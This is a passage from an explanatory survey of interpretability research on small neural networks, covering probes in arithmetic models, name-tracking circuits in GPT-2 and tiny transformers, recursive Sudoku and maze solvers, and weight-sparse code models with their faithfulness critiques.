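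For problems with 15 operations and the question at the end, the probe identified which quantities were necessary with 99.8% accuracy before the model wrote its first step. With 23 operations, its accuracy fell to 94.7%. The probe for dependence was right about 99% of the time even before the model had read the question, whereas always answering "no" would have been right 83% of the time. It also worked for quantities that were not needed for the answer.

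Ye and colleagues consider this a skill beyond what the training data require. But when the question comes last, a model reads the problem without any information about which quantities will matter, so working out all the dependencies may be useful preparation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes did almost as well on models that read the question first.

The probes also help explain the models' mistakes. When the researchers changed the question to ask about another quantity in the same problem, the models included more unnecessary steps. On the harder problems, the probe had wrongly marked between 76% and 83% of the unnecessary quantities as necessary before the model began to write. In incorrect solutions, the researchers looked at the first quantity the model calculated too early. The probe for necessary next steps, which was more than 98% accurate overall, was right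 about only 41% to 52% of these quantities.

However, Ye and colleagues didn't change the activations to see whether the model's solution would change too, so they haven't shown that the model uses this information. The match between the probes' errors and the model's is better evidence than the probes' accuracy alone, because it connects what the probes detect with what the model writes. But a confusing problem could cause errors in both, even if the model uses different information to choose its steps. A direct test, similar to the intervention on the Sudoku model, would be to make an unnecessary quantity look necessary in the activations and check whether the model then calculates it.

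The probing method also doesn't show when the model computes which quantities are necessary. The appended name passes through all 12 layers, where attention heads can attend to the problem, so the model might compute whether a quantity is necessary only after its name is appended. The control with random weights shows that training produced the ability to tell which quantities are necessary, but not that the model computes the complete list before it starts writing. The probes don't identify the heads and neurons that perform this computation either, so they explain much less of this model than the circuit for naked singles explains of the Sudoku model.

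### Depth and written steps

Ye and colleagues also compared models of different shapes, all trained on problems with up to 21 operations:

| Layers | Numbers in the residual stream | Relative number of weights | Accuracy at 21 operations | Accuracy at 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | about 2 | 71.7% | 27.3% |
| 20 | 576 | 1 | 99.8% | 87.4% |

The deeper model did far better with half as many weights. Doubling a 12-layer model's weights without adding layers raised its average accuracy over all the problem sets only from 91.9% to 92.1%.

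Probes on individual layers of a 20-layer model suggest why depth helps. Early layers identified necessary quantities only a step or two from the question, while later layers also identified more distant ones. The model may therefore work backwards from the question over successive layers. Ye and colleagues caution that one layer might handle several steps, so the number of layers doesn't strictly limit the length of a chain of reasoning.

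They also cite research suggesting that a model's capacity to store facts depends on its total size and hardly at all on its depth. If both findings hold more generally, a reasoning model with facts removed could be narrower but not much shallower. Its circuits might then span many layers, each with few neurons to devote to single features.

A model needs fewer layers if it writes down its planning as well as its calculation. In *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained a two-layer model with one attention head per layer and 144,384 weights to write out chains of rules such as "A implies B" and "B implies C". They traced its search for the next rule to induction heads. Only about 20% of training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, and they analysed only successful runs.

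*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) found that writing intermediate steps usually helped models with about a million weights solve unfamiliar bracket puzzles, and that replacing the steps with dots removed the benefit. The models still did poorly on puzzles well outside their training range. The study tested only the models' performance and did not examine their circuits.

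### Tracking names with 26 heads or two

The easiest way to check whether small models can serve as a guide to large ones is to look at a task that researchers have explained in both, such as indirect object identification. In a typical example, the text says that Mary and John went to a store, then continues "John gave a drink to". The model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once.

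Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and learned from ordinary text. It preferred the right name in 99.3% of their test sentences. Starting from the output, they replaced individual heads' activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the paths from that head to one later part of the model. This showed them which heads directly affected the output, and then which earlier heads affected those. They found a circuit that works like this:

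1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before and record its earlier position. Some of them are induction heads, which serve a different purpose here from their usual one.
2. At the end of the sentence, four heads read this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The full circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Two heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. Eight backup heads take over if the three copying heads are missing. When Wang and colleagues ablated those three, the circuit's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%.

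On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, had similar effects on the circuit and on the full model. But when the researchers searched for the sets whose removal would affect the two most differently, they found differences of up to 87% of the model's original preference, so their description of the circuit is missing something important. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer removed.

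Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task to sequences of three names. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary". Six names allow only 60 such sequences. The smallest successful model has one layer with two attention heads, no MLP and an eight-dimensional residual stream. Its matrices contain between 400 and 500 weights, about as many as ARC's 16-neuron network. It gets all 60 right, but it trained on all 60, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it can handle new sequences.

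A model with only one head failed. It attended about equally to the first two names and copied both, so each got roughly half of the probability. With two heads, one raises the scores of both names, and the other raises the score of the right name but lowers that of the repeated one:

first head: right name + repeated name

second head: right name − repeated name

total: 2 × right name

The trained heads follow these formulas only approximately. Adhikari measured the second head's output and found that it also points partly towards the sum of the two names. The explanation of how this head adds one name and subtracts the other is also less precise than the description of its output.

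| | GPT-2 small | Adhikari's smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ordinary text | 60 sequences of names |
| Heads in the circuit | 26, across several layers | 2, in one layer |
| How it avoids the repeated name | Attends to the other name instead | Subtracts the repeated name from the output |
| Backup heads | 8 | None |

Both circuits suppress the repeated name and depend partly on the names' positions. But GPT-2 first selects where to attend and then copies one name, while the small model copies both names and cancels one.

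Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head per layer, which solved the task differently. Its second head uses information from the first, especially to decide where to attend, which is more like GPT-2. Since the mechanism changes with the shape of even such a small network, it would be risky to assume that a large model uses any particular version. Researchers also found signs of different algorithms in similar networks trained on modular addition.

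Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models have to do many tasks at once. The induction heads in GPT-2's circuit may be an example, since they seem to do one job in this task and another elsewhere. But the small model differs from GPT-2 in too many ways to test this explanation. GPT-2 has to deal with real sentences, with names in different places, and work out that a name should come next at all. One could separate these causes by training a model as large as GPT-2 on the sequences of names alone. If it still developed dozens of heads and backups for the task, its size would be responsible rather than the other tasks.

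Someone who knew only the two-head circuit could have guessed that GPT-2 small would suppress the repeated name, but not how, and would have had no reason to expect the backup heads. GPT-2 small may itself be an imperfect guide to GPT-2 medium, the next larger version. In a preliminary look, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affect GPT-2 medium's output don't attend to either name.

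Studying GPT-2's own circuit did produce a useful prediction. Because the model detects repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected it to make more mistakes if both names appeared twice. When they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra sentence about John caused no such increase. This prediction can't be tested directly on Adhikari's model, which has only learned to handle sequences with exactly three names.

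## Small recursive networks that solve grid puzzles

The Sudoku transformer learned by imitating a program's moves and writes out its own moves one at a time. Two other small networks learned to solve harder puzzles from only the questions and finished answers, and they don't write out intermediate steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 19 million weights depending on the version and the puzzle. Neither model trained on ordinary text, and each type of puzzle needs its own trained network.

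There are three types of puzzle:

- Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles. They are so hard that a good solving program makes an average of 22 wrong guesses on each.
- Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The network must find the shortest path, which is always more than 110 steps long.
- ARC-AGI (which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center) gives two or three examples of how a coloured grid changes. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

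The networks train on more puzzles than the original datasets contain. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku puzzle, for example by swapping digits throughout, which gave about a million training puzzles.

| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
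| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |

The scores for large models are out of date. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. DeepSeek R1's zeros on Sudoku and mazes also date from 2025. Small networks have improved too. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites versions that solve about 97% of Sudoku-Extreme, and *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports 87% on Maze-Hard with 7 million weights. The comparison was unequal from the start, because the small networks were trained on the type of puzzle they had to solve.

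### Improving a draft

TRM keeps three lists of numbers for each cell of the grid: the question x, a draft answer y and a hidden state z that serves as working notes. Each list has 512 numbers. The network f has only two layers, and it does the following:

1. It starts with the same y and z for every puzzle.
2. It updates the notes six times: z ← f(x + y + z).
3. It updates the draft once: y ← f(y + z).
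4. It does steps 2 and 3 three times in all, which completes one improvement step. An output layer can then convert y into a digit for every cell.
5. It repeats this for up to 16 improvement steps.

The network therefore runs 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times on one puzzle, which makes the computation 672 layers deep. The same weights update both the notes and the draft. The presence of x distinguishes the two kinds of update, because x is included only when the network updates the notes.

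Training compares the draft with the right answer after every improvement step and adjusts the weights. Each adjustment accounts only for the current step, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives. Within each step, HRM's training also adjusted the weights as if only the last two of six updates mattered. This shortcut is justified if the state has almost stopped changing by then, which Jolicoeur-Martineau found unlikely. Using the same shortcut in TRM reduced its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 56.5%.

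The network also learns when to stop. Another output estimates the probability that the draft is correct, and training moves on to a new puzzle when that probability exceeds one half. HRM needed fewer than two improvement steps per Sudoku puzzle on average during training. On test puzzles it runs all 16 steps, so learning to stop mainly saves training time.

HRM has two four-layer networks, and TRM has one two-layer network. Wang and colleagues modelled HRM's networks on fast and slow processes in the brain, with a "high-level" state for planning and a "low-level" state for detailed work. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives a simpler explanation, in which the high-level state is the draft answer and the low-level state is the notes. In a Sudoku example, converting the high-level state into digits gave the solution, but converting the low-level state did not.

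Tests of modified versions of TRM support keeping two separate states, a draft and notes. Its Sudoku score fell to 71.9% with one state and to 77.6% with seven. Using separate networks to update the draft and the notes reduced the score to 82.4%. Doubling the number of layers reduced it to 79.5%, with fewer repetitions to compensate for the extra layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such small training sets, but has no theory of why repetition works so much better than a larger network.

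### What drives the scores on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested HRM on puzzles that are not public. It scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed or removed parts of the model and its training, using public puzzles on which the original scored 41%:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size, in place of the two networks, came within about 5 percentage points.
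- Allowing a second improvement step during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it.
- A model trained with up to 16 improvement steps did over 15 points better than one trained with a single step, even when both had only one step at test time.
- Training on only the 400 puzzles used for the test, without the other 560, still gave 31%.
- With 30 altered versions of each puzzle, the score was within 4% of the best. The original training used 1,000.

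The model trained on the examples from each test puzzle, but not on the answers it had to give. At test time it receives only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, so it must already have learned which rule the identifier stands for. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle without first training on its examples. ARC Prize compares this training to writing a program for each puzzle into the weights.

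The models store more learned information than their size suggests. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, every altered version of every ARC-AGI puzzle has its own list of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and up to 1,000 versions of each, that is up to 490 million learned numbers, about 70 times TRM's stated parameter count. These numbers store no facts about the world, but a complete explanation of the model would have to cover them. Sudoku and mazes are better tests of the proposal because their rules are the same in every puzzle.

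### Reasoning or guessing

Wang and colleagues left open which algorithm HRM uses. They converted its intermediate states into answers and looked at how those answers changed. On Sudoku, HRM seemed to try possibilities and backtrack from dead ends, while on mazes it seemed to explore several paths at once. These explanations meet only the weakest of the four standards, that of a plausible story.

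*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) tracks HRM's error and hidden state on individual Sudoku puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly with each improvement step. On a single puzzle, it usually falls quickly at first, stays level for many steps and then drops to zero almost at once. Sometimes the model instead reaches what Ren and Liu call a false fixed point, a state that gives a wrong answer and that further updates leave unchanged.

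Ren and Liu examined one puzzle for which HRM had both a true and a false fixed point. The model moved towards whichever was closer to its starting state. The false one broke fewer Sudoku rules than the states around it, so a process that gradually reduces conflicts could get stuck there. Ren and Liu don't claim that HRM minimises conflicts.

HRM also failed on some puzzles with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one about 25% of the time. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, and adding partly solved ones to the training data fixed this.

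Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing, and they increased its accuracy by giving it more chances to guess:

| Change | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Adding easier training puzzles | 59.9% |
| Voting among ten versions saved during training | 64.2% |
| Voting among copies of the puzzle with the digits relabelled | 73.2% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The sudden solutions are good evidence against steady refinement, but the gains from voting are weaker evidence of guessing. Taking the most common of several answers also improves large language models' results, even when they write out their reasoning. Guessing can also be part of reasoning in Sudoku. The solving program has to guess on these puzzles too, but it keeps track of its guesses so that it can undo them. Ren and Liu found no sign that HRM plans its search, but they didn't identify the computation that produces the sudden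 solutions.

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two trained versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 improvement steps instead of 16. The extra steps raised the share of puzzles solved from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without it. So most of the apparent failures at 16 steps were unfinished computations. Half of the late solutions in the attention version took more than 62 steps, and every puzzle that version had solved at any step was correct at step 512.

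The late solutions were sudden here too. In 99.3% of these cases, the draft's numbers changed more when the puzzle was solved than at any earlier step, and then the state quickly settled. On puzzles that remained unsolved, the state mostly didn't settle, so it looked more like it was still wandering than stuck at a false fixed point like those in HRM. The dataset's difficulty ratings didn't explain which puzzles remained unsolved.

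Krishna and colleagues also made tiny changes to solved states. A change shrank if it was in the direction the state was already moving. In the version with attention, a change in the most sensitive direction grew about 28-fold in one step, then shrank to about a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. In the version without attention, such a change was still almost twice its original size after 16 steps. They cite *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai and colleagues, 2026), which links prolonged reasoning in such models to temporary chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly. If a network's answer depends on such small differences, a simplified description of its updates may fail to predict the answer.

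### Searching the hidden state for features

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested HRM on Sudoku while freezing one of its two states after the first improvement step. Freezing the high-level state reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. This fits the idea that the high-level state is the draft.

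Rodrigues and Kang found a different result on mazes. From the fourth step onward, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step. The low-level state therefore seems to hold the developing path, although the two networks have the same design in both tasks. Most of the route already appears after the first update. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) likewise found in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* that the hidden state changes most sharply at the start on mazes, but over several steps on Sudoku.

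Rodrigues and Kang then looked for individual features. Their probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell in the model's answer broke a row, column or box rule. But removing the probes' directions affected the answers no more than removing random directions did. They also trained sparse autoencoders and removed the 50 most active features. This lowered cell accuracy by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

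Rodrigues and Kang also trained a version without HRM's training shortcut, to test whether the shortcut explained their result. Removing 50 features from this version lowered accuracy by almost 30 points, but it still made no difference whether the features were the most active or random. They conclude that the computation is spread across the hidden state. However, they acknowledge that the most active features aren't necessarily the most important. The model might also store the same information in several directions, so that removing one has little effect.

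In the Sudoku transformer, by contrast, changing just three directions nearly always changed the next move, even though that model is larger than HRM. It learned from step-by-step solutions, which may have led it to represent each step in a form that researchers can find. But the two models also differ in design, and the researchers used different puzzles and interventions. Testing this explanation would require training the same network with and without step-by-step solutions.

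### A short program that runs for a long time

HRM and TRM show that small networks can learn difficult searches without facts about the world, which supports part of the case for minimal reasoning models. They don't show that one such network can reason about many subjects, as Karpathy's cognitive core would have to.

Reusing the same weights makes a network easier to explain in one respect, because an account of one update would apply to all of them. But the results of even a simple rule can be hard to predict when it is applied many times. "Halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one" fully describes a procedure, but mathematicians still haven't proved that it always reaches 1. The Alignment Research Center had similar trouble with a network that applies 432 weights ten times.

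The intermediate steps are also harder to read than a written chain of thought. Researchers can convert the draft into digits after each step, but not the notes. On Sudoku, the draft and notes together contain about 100,000 numbers, all of which can change at each step.

Researchers have explained which parts of the design and training raise the scores, where HRM stores its draft on Sudoku, and how the hidden state behaves when TRM finds a solution. None of these studies explains how the weights carry out a single update, including how the network detects that a row already contains a 7 or selects which digits to change. Rodrigues and Kang suggest training recursive models in ways that favour a few separate features, so that researchers would have distinct parts to find.

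## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

OpenAI had already tried something close to what Rodrigues and Kang suggest, using small language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained so that as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Its first author, Leo Gao, also wrote the defence of ambitious interpretability. The method simplifies a model's connections but not its knowledge, so it gives some evidence on whether connections or facts make circuits hard to read.

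### Keeping only the largest weights

OpenAI wanted models with many more neurons than a dense model, but only a few dozen connections per neuron. Having so few connections makes it harder for a model to spread one concept over many neurons, or to use one neuron for many concepts.

The training differs from ordinary training in one step:

1. The training procedure updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
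2. In each matrix, it keeps the weights that are largest in size, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.
3. It repeats this after every update.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it larger than one of the weights that would otherwise be kept. The model starts out dense, and the fraction of nonzero weights falls steadily to its target during the first half of training. The rule applies to the embeddings as well as the attention and MLP weights. Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network, again keeping the largest.

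Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which they call channels. The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python code written by two of OpenAI's larger models. About 10 billion of those tokens came from especially simple and repetitive programs, an idea borrowed from TinyStories.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it chooses whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it chooses whether to put ".add" or "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. In others, it chooses whether "in" or a colon comes next in a loop, or whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Python's grammar determines most of the answers, so the tasks need hardly any facts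 about the world. They also need very little reasoning compared with Sudoku or the invented arithmetic problems.

The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. They divided the model as finely as possible. A node is a neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another is a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

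Trying every combination of nodes would take far too long, so a second training procedure makes the selection. It gives each node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. It then adjusts these numbers to reduce

task loss + penalty × number of nodes kept

while the model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure freezes every discarded node at its average activation over the training data, which is a stricter test than using averages over the task's own prompts. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

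On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues analyzed three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each and testing their descriptions with activation patching. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so these three may be easier to explain than the other 17.

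### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the model's vocabulary, an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark is a single token, and there is one such token for each type of quotation mark. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embeddings of the two opening tokens write to different residual channels.
2. In the first layer, two MLP neurons combine these channels. One acts as a quote detector, which gives a positive number for both types of quotation mark. The other acts as a type classifier, which gives a positive number for double and a negative number for single.
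3. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the end of the string is always about the same positive number, so it attends mainly to the opening quotation mark.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

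Some invented round numbers show how this plays out. Suppose 20 tokens follow an opening double quotation mark. The detector and the classifier are both 1 at the quotation mark and 0 everywhere else, and the query is 5. The head's attention scores are then 5 for the quotation mark and 0 for the other tokens. Attention turns a score s into a share proportional to eˢ, so the quotation mark gets

e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 20) ≈ 148 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.88

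of the attention. The head writes 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 at the end of the string. For a single quotation mark, the classifier is −1 and the head writes −0.88.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the query can be treated as constant across their whole range of training data, not just on the task. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the loss less than a fifth as much as removing it did, so the simplification is reasonable.

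The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The researchers hope that with so few edges, one could find such a circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first. But the other 32 edges remain unexplained, and some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

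In the second task, the model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that the model does this in three steps. First, the embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. Next, a head in layer 2 adds these up and spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, which means that it computes an average:

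depth signal = number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens

Finally, a head in layer 4 uses this depth signal as its query. When no token scores highly enough, the head's attention goes to a built-in alternative, so the head does almost nothing until the signal passes a threshold. Above the threshold, the head raises the score of the double bracket.

An average is a poor way to count, because it depends on the length of the text. If the threshold were 0.15, the model would behave like this:

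| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.07 | One bracket (wrong) |

These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then observed them. A comment containing extra opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Long nested lists made even the unpruned model close them with one bracket, and the failures varied with the size of the depth signal.

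This meets the standard of correct prediction on new inputs, as the prediction about repeated names did for GPT-2 small. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the misleading comment also caused errors in dense models. The shared failure on long lists suggests that dense models may also take an average, although other mechanisms could also become less reliable as a list gets longer. The tokens that dense models predict poorly are largely the ones that sparse models predict poorly, which suggests more generally that the two may use similar mechanisms.

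The circuit is more complicated than this description of it. The layer after the averaging head computes nearly the same signal again and adds it to the same channel. After checking that the two signals rose and fell together, Gao and colleagues removed the second and strengthened the first to compensate. They warn that such merging can hide superposition if the two signals aren't the same. The six channels in the simplified description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. Someone following the weights alone would probably not find this circuit.

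The third circuit determines whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. When the code defines the variable, one head copies the variable's name to the position of the value, either "set()" or an empty string. When the name appears again, another head attends to the position carrying that name and copies the value from it. Induction heads work in a similar way. Gao and colleagues consider this description only partly complete.

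### More room, fewer connections and a high price

The comparison of circuit sizes bears on the proposal's second premise, that stored facts make circuits harder to read. The sparse and dense models predicted code about equally well, so they had probably learned a similar amount about it, yet the sparse model's circuits were far smaller. Much of the dense circuits' size must therefore come from how the model arranges its computation, and researchers can reduce that size without removing knowledge. Removing knowledge might also help, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this because they never varied how much the models knew.

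The meaning of "small model" also matters. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. If the model is instead widened with the same number of nonzero weights, it becomes more capable and its circuits shrink. A wider model has more places to put those connections, and fewer connections per neuron. The Alignment Research Center's hand-built network was likewise easier to follow than the trained one, although it had 22 neurons instead of 16. A model may therefore be easier to explain if it has few connections but many neurons, whereas supporters of minimal reasoning models usually aim to reduce total size.

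Training for longer improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also haven't managed to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The greatest practical obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while everything else on the chip can do about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, most of the fast units' operations are wasted multiplying by zero. A chip designed for sparse models would still need extra space for wiring to deliver each weight separately. Better software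 and training methods could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

The extra computation that sparsity requires would remove much of the appeal of a minimal reasoning model. Karpathy's cognitive core would have about a thousandth as many weights as the largest models, but if making it sparse multiplied its computation by several hundred, most of the saving in computation would disappear. This might be acceptable for a model that researchers only want to study, but not for one meant to run all day on a personal computer.

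### Bridges to a dense model

Since dense models will continue to need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and learn bridges that translate between the two models' activations. There is one bridge before each attention component and each MLP. Its encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder turns them back.

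Training rewards three things besides predicting the next token. The translated activations should resemble the real ones at the same point in the other model. The sparse model should be able to take over from the dense model at any bridge and finish the computation with nearly the same output, and the reverse should also work. Without the last two requirements, the two models could have similar activations but use them differently.

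With the bridges in place, a researcher can find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the dense one. Suppose the channel's activation is a for the current text and a′ for a text that differs in one respect. If d is the list of numbers by which the decoder translates this channel, the change to the dense model's activations is

change = s × (a′ − a) × d

where s is a strength between 0 and 1.

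Gao and colleagues tried this twice, with a four-layer dense model. In the first experiment, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's type classifier to the value it takes for a single quotation mark. Translating this change into the dense model steeply increased the probability that it would close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second experiment, the text ended with "return True", which should be followed by a new line. They changed a channel that marks lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

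They present these results as preliminary. They chose the channels by hand, and both tasks are very simple. Changing an activation shows only that the dense model responds to that information, not that its weights compute it the way the sparse model's weights do. The bridges might also translate well between two models that compute similar activations in different ways.

The team has two plans for using sparse models to learn about larger ones. The first is to train a series of interpretable models up to roughly GPT-3's ability, then look for the same circuits in frontier models. The team says in its announcement post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that fully interpreting even a model of that level could greatly help develop a theory of cognition. The second plan is to train a bridged sparse model only on text related to one important behaviour, such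 as deception or refusal, which would take much less computation than covering everything a frontier model does. Other researchers start from a trained model instead. For example, Yan and colleagues (2026) replace its attention and MLP matrices with sparse factors in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*.

### Whether pruning finds the model's real circuits

A pruning procedure that searches thousands of nodes might find a combination that does the task even if the original model does it differently. Earlier researchers got good results on vision tasks just by selecting parts of networks with random weights. In February 2026, Jacob Drori tested whether something similar happens in sparse transformers. His post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

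Drori trained one dense and three sparse transformers on simple children's stories. Each has two layers:

| Width of the residual stream | Fraction of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Drori used three tasks. In the first, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". The second is a simplified form of indirect object identification, where the model has to continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In the third, it has to choose whether a sentence should end with a full stop or a question mark. Drori mostly reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks, and two of them did on the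 third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they didn't describe what the complete model does.

The first came from a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit was still very small, though larger than the one for the real pronoun task, which took about 10 nodes.

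The second sign was that a pruned circuit lacked the attention pattern used by the complete model. In the complete model, one head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit contained no queries or keys for that head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were strong for names and close to zero for everything else. For example, with the invented numbers for the string-closing circuit, equal attention to all 21 tokens would make the head write 1/21, or about 0.05, instead of 0.88, but the output would still have the right sign.

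Third, some nodes changed meaning. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning, so it can't have helped choose the punctuation in the original model.

The fourth sign is the most serious for anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour. When Drori pruned for the simplified name task, the two people in each sentence always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. One complete model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first method. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that met the target. Many of these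 circuits used only the second method and got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong.

Drori traces part of the problem to the rescaling operation in transformers, which brings the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it. Suppose the stream has size 10, and the part that favours the right answer has size 1. After the stream is rescaled to size 1, that part has size 0.1. If pruning removes nearly everything except a fifth of the useful part, the remaining stream has size 0.2 and almost all of it favours the right answer, so after rescaling the useful part has size nearly 1. The circuit then gives a confident answer using a fraction of what the original model used. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this change doesn't solve the problem.

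Commenters on the post mostly accepted the criticism and discussed remedies. Drori had set discarded nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. One commenter had generally found the opposite, but called the evidence about changed nodes and attention very clear. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

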